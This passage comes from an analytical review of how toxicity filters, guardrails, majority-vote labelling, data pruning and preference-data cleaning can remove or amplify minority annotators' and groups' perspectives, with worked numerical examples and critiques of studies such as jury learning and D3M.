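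Xu and colleagues blame two faults in the labelled comments. Annotators misread the dialect, and the names of minority groups appear often in comments that really are toxic, because much online abuse is aimed at minorities. Recruiting annotators who know the dialect would help only with the first. A classifier trained on perfectly labelled comments could still learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, unless the dataset contained many ordinary comments that use the word.

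The researchers discarded some minority judgements themselves. Before training, they dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because agreement was low. In the worked example, that rule deletes all 20 contested comments, since G makes up 30% of the annotators. The rule is also lopsided, because it keeps comments that most annotators called toxic, even when agreement was just as low. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, it stays in the training data, although the four who found it harmless may be the ones who speak the dialect. Xu and colleagues did not test whether keeping the contested comments would have reduced the harm they found.

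### How much do newer filters remove?

Filtering is still common. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A language whose web pages are mostly harmless therefore loses the same share of its text as one whose pages are full of abuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content among the material removed before training.

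Newer filters often show the same preference as older ones. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep white-aligned English than African American English. To estimate how much text filters remove, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked up the people named on those pages and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

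| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list, as used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Slur list (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| The toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
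| Quality filter: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter: resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Women lost more mentions than men of the same origin under nearly every toxicity filter, although the classifiers removed less than 1% of any group. The sexual-word list removed the most, and part of that loss was probably intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The method counts only mentions of people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it cannot measure how the filters affect text that a group writes.

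The two quality filters removed far more text than any toxicity filter and disproportionately affected men. According to *SLAyiNG* (2025), a community-checked dataset of queer slang, quality filters also seem more likely than toxicity classifiers to have removed such slang. Developers who stop filtering for toxicity may therefore save less minority writing than they expect.

### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is a broader audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrails. Guardrails are models that check a chatbot's input and output and block whatever they classify as unsafe, so they can suppress a subject even if it remains in the training data.

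The four filters were the sexual-word list, the slur list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from a research benchmark. The researchers searched about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged.

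| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

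All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and of women more often. Among the filters, only the sexual-word list did so by a large margin. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate. The results are therefore strong evidence against the sexual-word list, which is old, but only weak evidence against toxicity classifiers.

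The largest gap was for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned it, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and the sexual-word list flagged 99.3%. Rates this close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from similar pages, perhaps pornographic ones. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how the systems treat ordinary text about Central Americans.

These percentages don't apply to the web as a whole. According to the paper, the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100% for every group, and they total only 77% for cisgender mentions. But the sentences were clearly unusual. In the earlier study of named people, the same sexual-word list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions.

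Looking only at flagged sentences can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 sentences on the web. The filters flag 20 of the first group's sentences, 10 of them for sexual words, and 10 of the second group's, 8 of them for sexual words. The sexual-word list accounts for 50% of the first group's flagged sentences and 80% of the second's, yet it deletes more of the first group's text. To show that transgender people lose a larger share of their text, the audit would need rates for all sentences, flagged or not.

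Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail also judged between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe, so the filters missed text they might be expected to catch. Llama Guard mostly flagged privacy and intellectual property issues, which none of the filters was built to detect.

### What two annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students could describe the harm that keeping or removing a sentence might do. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences filters flagged and 91.3% of those guardrails flagged.

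Some of the flags were plainly mistakes. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about examining warts by scraping off a little rough skin. Other systems flagged what looks like a review that names an African American drag queen as one of the most compelling characters. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences), followed by expressing a political view (54) and representing a group (37).

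Other choices are more debatable. The annotators recommended keeping 22 sentences because they made sex workers visible, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad". They recommended removing 41 others because they treated sex workers as commodities. A developer could reasonably want to remove both kinds.

The two students gave the same verdict on 85% of the 500 sentences, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. If both wanted to remove about the same share, these figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of the sentences, but only about 9% would have been removed by both. The share worth keeping would then be 91% if one vote to keep is enough, or 76% if both students must vote to keep.

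The researchers also deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These sentences are likely to be borderline, so 88.5% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of flagged text. Asking people what harm a deletion might do could have made them more reluctant to delete. The finding that the filters flag many harmless sentences is convincing, but the exact percentage is not. The researchers call the annotation a first pass and plan to recruit a more diverse group.

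### The case for filtering

Minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, so they could also benefit if models never learn from it. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this by training small models on about 100 million words of text in which roughly 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative.

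Deleting all the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced the model's language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced language ability by a similar amount but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic text and not just from having less data. This is good evidence for filtering, although a large model may behave differently from this small one.

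This finding is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. A model can repeat fewer stereotypes about Black people and also become worse at understanding how some of them write.

Filtering may also make models harder to misuse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that once a model has learned harmful material, later training tends to hide it without removing it. They changed the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by combining filtering with rewritten text, examples of refusals and warning tags. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks, though filtering alone does not explain the improvement.

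Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that keeping some toxic text in the training data can help make a model less toxic. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added increasing amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models became more toxic, but they also developed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. With the right amount of 4chan text, the final model was less toxic than one trained only on clean data. 4chan text doesn't represent minority voices, but the result weakens the argument that developers must accept the loss of harmless minority text to get a safe model.

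### Less damaging filters

One alternative is to separate text that discusses harm from text that promotes it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sort web pages into safe, "topical" and toxic. A page on suicide prevention is topical and is kept, while one that encourages suicide is toxic and is removed. They prompted GPT-4o to do the sorting and compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 pages. The experts agreed with 87% of its toxic labels, and it found 79% of the pages they judged toxic. The corresponding figures for Perspective were 80% and 51%.

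The system was weaker on hate and violence, where only 73% of the pages it flagged were toxic and it caught 61% of all toxic pages. GPT-4o is too expensive to run on the whole web, so Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate it. On hate and violence, only 59% of the smaller model's flags matched GPT-4o's. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported on harm without endorsing it, so the filter could still remove a news story about an attack on a minority.

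Another option is to rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn a web page about postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This keeps the subject but loses the original wording, so it would not preserve a dialect or a victim's own account. Trhlik and colleagues found that rewriting toxic sentences with a language model reduced bias much less than deleting them, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

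Maini and colleagues also keep some harmful passages and insert a warning tag, so that the model learns to recognise such text and can avoid producing it. Tagging preserves the most text, but if a biased classifier tags harmless tweets in African American English, the model may learn to avoid the dialect.

Before using any filter, developers can check how often it flags each group's text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing these rates alongside every word list. Such checks appear to be rare. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier name the makers of Dolma as a notable exception for testing their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. They also found that most developers do not release the code needed to repeat their filtering.

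## Does removing minority perspectives improve a model?

Removing a minority's answers can raise a model's score, but whether the model has improved depends on whose answers the test uses. Suppose one model in the worked example copies the seven majority annotators perfectly and another copies G.

| Test | Model that copies the seven | Model that copies G |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels by majority vote | 100% | 80% |
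| G's labels | 80% | 100% |
| All 1,000 individual answers | 94% | 86% |
| The 700 answers left after deleting G's | 100% | 80% |

The first model scores 100% on a majority-vote test although it misses 20 of the 30 comments that G calls toxic. Deleting G's answers from the training data can't lower the highest score a model can reach on that test, regardless of how the deletion affects G. Such tests are common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 whose makers settled disagreements by majority vote.

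If the developer also deletes G's answers from the test data, the score can rise without any change in the model. In the last two rows, the first model goes from 94% to 100% because nobody who disagrees with it is left. The same can happen with gold labels when only three of the ten annotators read each comment, since about four of the 20 contested comments then end up labelled toxic. No model can predict which four, so the best average score is about 96%. Deleting G before the vote raises that score to 100%, although the best strategy in both cases is to call every contested comment harmless.

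### Agreed and disputed posts

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how much an overall score can hide. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT and tested them against majority labels on 1,892 posts. The workers had disagreed about roughly half of these posts.

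| Labels used for training | All posts | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Disputed posts where the model matched an outvoted worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% |
| Share of workers who chose each label | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| Each worker's own labels, with one head per worker | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% |

Dropping disputed posts from the test would raise the first model's reported accuracy from 69% to 80%. The 58% accuracy on disputed posts is partly due to the test itself, since three different workers might have reversed a two-to-one vote.

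Training on majority labels discards every outvoted answer. The difference between the first and third rows, 0.3 percentage points, is therefore a rough estimate of what that removal gains when the test also uses majority labels. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' experiments on the Gab corpus, the model that kept each annotator's answers scored about two F1 points higher, and on GoEmotions the results were mixed. These experiments give little reason to expect that discarding dissent will improve a model's score, even on majority labels.

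Keeping the answers did little to help dissenters in HateXplain either. The third model had heads for the 106 workers with at least 50 training posts each, but it averaged the heads' predictions into a single prediction. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide a minority view that individual heads have learned.

The third model was at least less confident when it was wrong. On posts that workers had labelled hateful or offensive, but never normal, its average confidence in its mistakes was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

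The disagreements in HateXplain do not look like simple misreading, because workers who disagreed often highlighted the same words to justify their labels. In 73% of pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the words both workers highlighted made up at least 30% of the words either highlighted. Some pairs who chose different labels highlighted exactly the same words. Deleting such posts would therefore remove some considered judgements. HateXplain has no demographic data, so nobody can tell whether those judgements came from a particular group.

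### Removing noise within a group

Some removal helps, even when the test uses each group's own answers. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different demographic groups would judge politeness and offensiveness, then tested them on annotators whose answers were not in the training data. They compared four kinds of training labels: every annotator's separate answers, majority vote, MACE's labels, and the labels that NUTMEG infers for each group.

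NUTMEG's labels worked best for politeness, and even majority vote often did better than keeping every answer. A model trained on every answer learns the annotators' mistakes as well as their views. NUTMEG's advantage over MACE suggests that removing noise helped but removing the groups' differences did not.

Ivey and colleagues suggest that the choice of labels made no significant difference on the offensiveness task because the groups did not differ systematically on it. For example, some annotators objected to vulgar language in encouraging remarks, but this disagreement did not follow demographic lines.

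### What pruning does to the worst-served group

Data pruning deletes part of a training set, usually to save computing power. Many methods rank examples by how difficult they are for a model, then keep only part of the ranking. One difficulty score, EL2N, is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the example's label.

In the worked example, suppose a model gives each contested comment a 30% chance of being toxic and every other comment a chance of either 0% or 100%. The EL2N score for each of G's "toxic" answers on the contested comments is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or 0.99. The score is 0.42 for the other seven annotators' answers on those comments and 0 for all remaining answers. A developer who keeps the 94% of the 1,000 answers with the lowest scores deletes exactly G's 60 dissenting answers.

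Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested pruning on ten datasets and reported each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. These are groups of examples rather than annotators. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model that learns to recognise backgrounds does well on average but fails on waterbirds shown against land.

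The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of the ten datasets after pruning to 40% of the data. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and CelebA contains pictures of celebrities.

| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 77.4% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| Easiest by EL2N | 30.2% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 79.0% |
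| Hardest by EL2N | 74.6% | 63.0% | 46.0% | 38.3% |
| Most typical, ignoring labels | 37.1% | 79.3% | 58.3% | 78.9% |

Keeping the examples that were easiest by EL2N gave lower worst-group accuracy than random pruning on all ten datasets except CelebA. Some models in the study also lost more than ten points of average accuracy, so the losses were not always confined to one group. But average accuracy can also miss losses in the worst group. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only 10% of Waterbirds, models with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy.

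Keeping the hardest examples worked better than random pruning on six of the ten datasets, but worse on both text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Hard examples include mislabelled ones as well as rare ones. When the researchers kept very little data, leaving out the hardest 3% sometimes raised worst-group accuracy.

The score in the last row measures how far an example lies from the centre of a cluster of similar examples. On CivilComments, this score barely distinguished the rarer groups from the common ones, so pruning by it did the rarer groups little harm. Pruning by the same score did more harm to the rarer groups on Waterbirds.

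These results are good evidence that removing examples that are difficult for a model can harm a minority while average performance still looks good. They are weaker evidence about removing dissenting annotators, because a waterbird pictured on land is still correctly labelled, whereas G's answers contradict other people's. The experiments also deleted 60% of the data, far more than most label cleaning would. The effect also depends on which data the developer removes. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) argues that pruning an over-represented group can reduce bias.

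### Preference data

The case for removal looks strongest in research on preference data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning such data. One used a committee of six publicly available reward models. If a person preferred reply A but a reward model gave reply B a higher score, that counted as one vote that the person's answer was wrong. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B, a language model, on the cleaned data and scored its replies with another reward model.

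| Treatment of people's answers | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove an answer if most of the committee contradicts it | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse an answer if most of the committee contradicts it | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove an answer only if all six contradict it | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

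Removing answers that most of the six-member committee contradicted raised the average score on all four datasets. Removing only the answers that all six members contradicted lowered it on three, even though the first rule also removes those answers. This is hard to explain if contradicted answers are simply harmful, because removing the most contradicted ones should then have helped.

The judge that produces the scores also resembles the committee, since both are reward models trained to predict what people generally prefer. This gives an advantage to a model trained on answers the committee accepts. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare replies, a somewhat different check, but neither judge represents the people whose answers the committee rejected.

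Other researchers report similar gains. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a method that keeps only examples on which several evaluators agree. Training on just 1,871 such examples improved the language model Mistral-7B on general benchmarks, although the paper rejects the broader claim that less data is always better. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that training on a full dataset works much worse as its preferences conflict more, and that selecting data limits the decline.

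*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reversed people's answers when two reward models disagreed with them. Human checkers agreed with 92% of the reversals. This is good evidence that most of the original answers were either mistakes or unusual preferences, but it doesn't show which. If only one person in ten prefers a certain style of reply, most checkers will approve of reversing that person's answer.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite filter, which keeps a minority's preferences only where they differ from a general reward model's predictions. These are the most informative answers in the dataset for modelling that minority.

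### What the dual-use claim's sources document

Vitsakis and colleagues call removing marginalised perspectives to improve performance a "concerning practice" and cite two papers for it, but neither paper documents developers doing this deliberately.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to measure and reduce gender bias. Several of the methods it describes add information. Gender-swapping doubles the training data by adding a copy of every sentence with the genders exchanged. Gender tagging marks each sentence with the speaker's gender, so that a translation system can choose between the French "heureux" and "heureuse" for "happy".

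In other methods covered by the review, researchers have altered the lists of numbers that represent words so that "homemaker", for example, is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". This removes a stereotype from the model without removing anyone's judgement from the data. Sun and colleagues also warn that some techniques may make a model perform worse, so the review does not describe removing minority perspectives to improve performance. The closest it comes to describing their loss is a warning that biased systems may discourage minorities from using them, which would leave less data from those people in future.

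In the second source, Xu and colleagues show that making a model less toxic also harmed its handling of minority language. The treatment made the model worse at predicting harmless text in white-aligned English too, so it isn't an example of improving general performance at a minority's expense. They dropped contested comments from their training data but did not identify whose views they were dropping.

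Vitsakis and colleagues report experiments on finding clusters, but none on how deleting one affects a model. Their warning is about something a developer could do with the method, but the two citations don't show that developers already do it.

### Suppressing minority preferences on purpose

Research on image generators offers a closer match. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, set out to find minority preferences and reduce their influence. They distinguish mistakes from "valid but niche preferences" that may reflect personal taste or cultural differences, but their method suppresses both.

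They illustrate the second kind with two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Of 25 people they asked, 18 preferred the left picture and seven the right. The dataset records a preference for the right one, so this is the sort of answer the method is meant to weaken.

The method doesn't need to know who gave an answer. During training, it compares the current image model with averaged earlier versions of it and calculates two quantities for each pair of pictures:

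- *c*, which is high when the versions tend to disagree with the person's choice;
- *s*, which is high when the strength of the versions' preference varies a lot.

It multiplies them to get *u* = *s* × *c*, and gives the answer a weight of

weight = 1 / (1 + k*u*)

With k set to 10, the value used for the smaller of the study's two image models, an answer with *u* = 0.1 keeps half its normal influence and one with *u* = 1 keeps about 9%. The method also pushes the model to be more confident about answers with a low *u*. Because the method multiplies the two quantities, an answer that every version contradicts equally strongly has *s* = 0 and keeps its full weight. The method can therefore miss a minority preference that the model consistently contradicts.

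Zhang and colleagues trained on about 959,000 preferences. The score from ImageReward, an automatic judge of generated pictures, rose from 0.16 with ordinary training to 0.43 on the smaller model, and from 0.87 to 0.95 on the larger one. To show that minority answers do harm, the researchers also reversed 20% of the answers at random, which cut the smaller model's score under ordinary training to 0.00. But random reversals are artificial mistakes, and the researchers partly acknowledge this when they note that real minority answers are distributed differently.

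The gain may not come entirely from suppressing minority preferences. With 30% of the answers reversed, the new method still scored 0.31, well above the score for ordinary training on the original answers. The evaluation used only automatic judges of general preference and visual appeal, so it didn't test whether the seven people who preferred the right-hand picture would like the new model's pictures less. The scores from these judges could have improved because the method served the majority better at the minority's expense, or because it mainly removed mistakes.

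This is deliberate suppression of minority preferences to get a better score, and the paper openly presents it as a benefit. The suppression does not show that anyone singled out a marginalised group, because the method uses no information about the annotators.

Researchers sometimes also exclude small groups for statistical reasons. Ivey and colleagues designed their method to preserve minority views, but before training their models of politeness and offensiveness, they removed every demographic group that had supplied 5% or less of the answers, because there was too little data to represent it.

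## How can the same methods amplify marginalised groups?

A developer can give a marginalised group more influence by recruiting its members as annotators, weighting their predicted answers more heavily, choosing training examples that help the model serve them, or changing the texts the model learns from.

### Recruiting in-group annotators

The most direct approach is to ask the people a text is about. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) set up three pools of American raters: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a screening test. The researchers left ambiguous comments about African American or LGBTQ people out of the test, because grading those answers would have meant deciding in advance what the study was meant to find out.

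Five raters from each pool then judged each of 25,500 comments on news articles, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans and another third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people.

The pools agreed on most comments. On a four-point scale, each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by a point or more on about 12% of comments. Some of these gaps would appear even between two groups of five raters from the same pool. The specialised pools were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient, so the differences largely cancelled out. LGBTQ raters had only about 4% higher odds than the control pool of giving a more toxic rating. African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity but had about 40% higher odds of seeing a threat.

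These averages hide sharp disagreements over particular comments. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, and none of the control raters, applied the toxic label to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Of the comments where the pools' averages differed by a point or more, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those where the averages matched.

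Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on each pool's answers. The table shows how often each model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test set | Control pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | African American pool's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences that mention identities | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
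| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool produced the best model on every test. But the test labels did not come from specialised pools, so, as Goyal and colleagues point out, a majority of ordinary annotators still decides which model counts as best.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) uses in-group annotators' answers as the gold labels for testing as well as training. The researchers started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They then used GPT-4o to write a conversation around many of the statements, which brought the total to 6,822 posts. A pool of 828 Americans supplied about 40,000 labels, or six per post, half from members of the group and half from outsiders.

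In-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed, out-group annotators usually saw harm where the group's own members saw none, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. In posts about Asian people, out-group annotators more often missed harm that group members saw. Amplifying a group's view can therefore mean removing fewer posts.

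| Model | Agreement with in-group labels |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard | 68.7% |
| o4-mini, the best existing model tested | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training on this dataset | 64.3% |
| The same model, trained on out-group labels | 72.3% |
| The same model, trained on a majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| The same model, trained on in-group labels | 75.2% |

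The three moderation tools average 63.6%. That is a poor score, because about 60% of the posts in the dataset are not toxic, so a program that labelled every post "not toxic" would do nearly as well.

The model trained on in-group labels beat the best existing model by 5.5 percentage points, but most of its improvement from training did not depend on whose labels it used. Training Llama on out-group labels raised its score by 8 points, and using in-group labels instead added another 2.9. The test contains only 669 posts, so the difference between in-group labels and a majority vote is about two posts.

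The result also depends on whose answers count as correct in the test. If the two sides disagree on 27.5% of the test posts, a model that copied the out-group perfectly would score 72.5%, almost exactly what the model trained on out-group labels achieved. Suvarna and colleagues therefore decided whose view counts before they measured anything, as a developer does when testing against a majority vote.

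There is a good argument for their choice. They asked annotators whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, and members of that group are better placed to know, even though they often disagree among themselves.

### Choosing a jury

Recruiting a new pool of annotators for every task is expensive. Jury learning, mentioned earlier, instead lets a developer choose among annotators who have already labelled a dataset. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step procedure.

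1. The developer describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. A description can be broad ("conservative") or narrow ("Black LGBTQ+ woman").
2. The system randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment.
4. The system averages the twelve predicted ratings, or takes a majority vote if the answers are yes or no.
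5. It repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries reached different verdicts.

Using the median limits the damage when the model is wrong about a few jurors, but it helps much less when the model misjudges most of them in the same way.

The jury model combines a representation of the text with embeddings for the annotator and the annotator's groups. Gordon and colleagues trained it on a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated comments from 0 to 4. Its average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a version given only the person's groups and 0.90 for an ordinary model. For Black annotators, the ordinary model's error was 1.12 and the jury model's was 0.65.

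To see the effect of the seats, suppose the worked example has 1,000 annotators instead of ten, still with 30% from G, and the model predicts every annotator's label correctly. A contested comment needs seven of the twelve votes to count as toxic.

| Jury | Share of juries that call a contested comment toxic |
|---|---|
| All twelve seats filled at random | 4% |
| Six seats reserved for G, six filled at random | 88% |
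| Seven seats reserved for G | 100% |

Giving G its proportional share of the seats therefore changes almost nothing. Reserving half the seats is usually enough, because the randomly chosen half nearly always includes at least one more member of G. Gordon and colleagues suggest reserving seats by topic, for example by adding six women when a post is about sexual harassment. This has much the same effect as raising a group's weight for texts about that group.

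The rule for combining jurors' ratings matters as much as how seats are allocated. Gordon and colleagues averaged the ratings in their experiments and counted a comment as toxic if the average was at least 1. If G's members rate a contested comment 4 and everyone else rates it 0, three members of G are enough to reach that average. About 75% of random juries have at least three, so the median verdict is "toxic" even without reserved seats. A developer could remove that influence by switching to a majority vote, without changing who sits on the jury.

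Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 of the designs were usable. In the original dataset, 74% of the annotators were white. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share in the dataset and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. These juries reversed an ordinary classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly comments on which the original annotators disagreed more than average.

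The juries represented the chosen people well, predicting their ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier. But the 13.6% figure doesn't measure how much the choice of jurors mattered, because the comparison changed both the model and the mix of people. A jury with the same mix as the original dataset would also have reversed some decisions, and running one would have separated the two effects.

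The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A moderator could use this search to learn that a post stays up only because the jury has too few Muslim members. Someone who wanted the post to stay up could use the same search to find out how many Muslim jurors to leave out. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could deliberately exclude a relevant group.

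Jury learning can amplify only the people in the dataset. The interface does not let users reserve seats for a group with too few members to fill them repeatedly, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions for this reason.

### Selecting examples by their effect on a group

Another approach is to choose which training examples to keep, without changing the annotators. In the pruning experiments described earlier, keeping the easiest examples often harmed the group that a model already served worst. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) introduces D3M, a method that also deletes data but chooses the deletions to help that group.

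1. Train a model on all the data. For each training example, estimate how much it helps or hurts the model's performance on each example in a separate validation set. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so the researchers use a tool called TRAK, which estimates the effects from how each example would adjust the model's parameters.
2. Average these effects within each group in the validation set. This gives τᵢ(g), the effect of training example *i* on group *g*.
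3. Combine the averages into one score, with more weight for groups that the model serves badly:

   Aᵢ = Σ w(g) × τᵢ(g), where w(g) = exp(loss on g) / Σ exp(loss on each group)

4. Delete every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts its examples. All the weight could instead go to the group with the highest loss, but that might neglect another group whose loss is also high.

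The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group in four datasets. The first two use pictures of celebrities.

| Training data | Young or old | Blond or not | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| All groups cut to the same size | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| D3M without any group labels | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

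Careful deletion can serve a minority better than keeping all the data. In the first dataset, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men, so an ordinary model does badly on young men and old women. Cutting the groups to the same size means deleting about 30,000 of the 50,000 pictures. D3M deleted about 10,000 and did better. Many of the pictures in the categories it scored lowest had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey.

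The version in the last row finds its own groups. It finds the direction along which the validation examples differ most in the training data they depend on, then treats the validation examples at one end as a group. On MultiNLI, the researchers chose the direction by inspecting the results, so that test was not fully automatic.

The same scores can also harm the groups they are meant to help. Suppose the model's loss is 1 higher for G than for everyone else, which gives G a weight of 0.73 and the others 0.27. Three training examples have the following effects.

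| Example | Effect on G | Effect on others | D3M score | D3M | D3M with the sign reversed | Scoring by the effect on others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.34 | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| B | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.21 | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| C | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.20 | Keep | Delete | Keep |

Reversing the sign deletes A, the example that helps G most, and keeps B, which hurts G. It also deletes C, which helps everyone, so the model would probably get worse for the majority too. A developer who cares only about performance has more reason to use the rule in the last column, which sets G's weight to zero and deletes only A. The developer need not be hostile towards G, because selecting data by its effect on a validation set with few examples from G is nearly the same thing.

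Jain and colleagues define groups by what is in a picture or sentence and treat the validation labels as correct. Amplifying a group's judgement would require a validation set labelled by that group. In the worked example, D3M would treat a model that copies the majority as correct unless someone replaced the gold labels with G's answers.

### Removing or rewriting stereotypes

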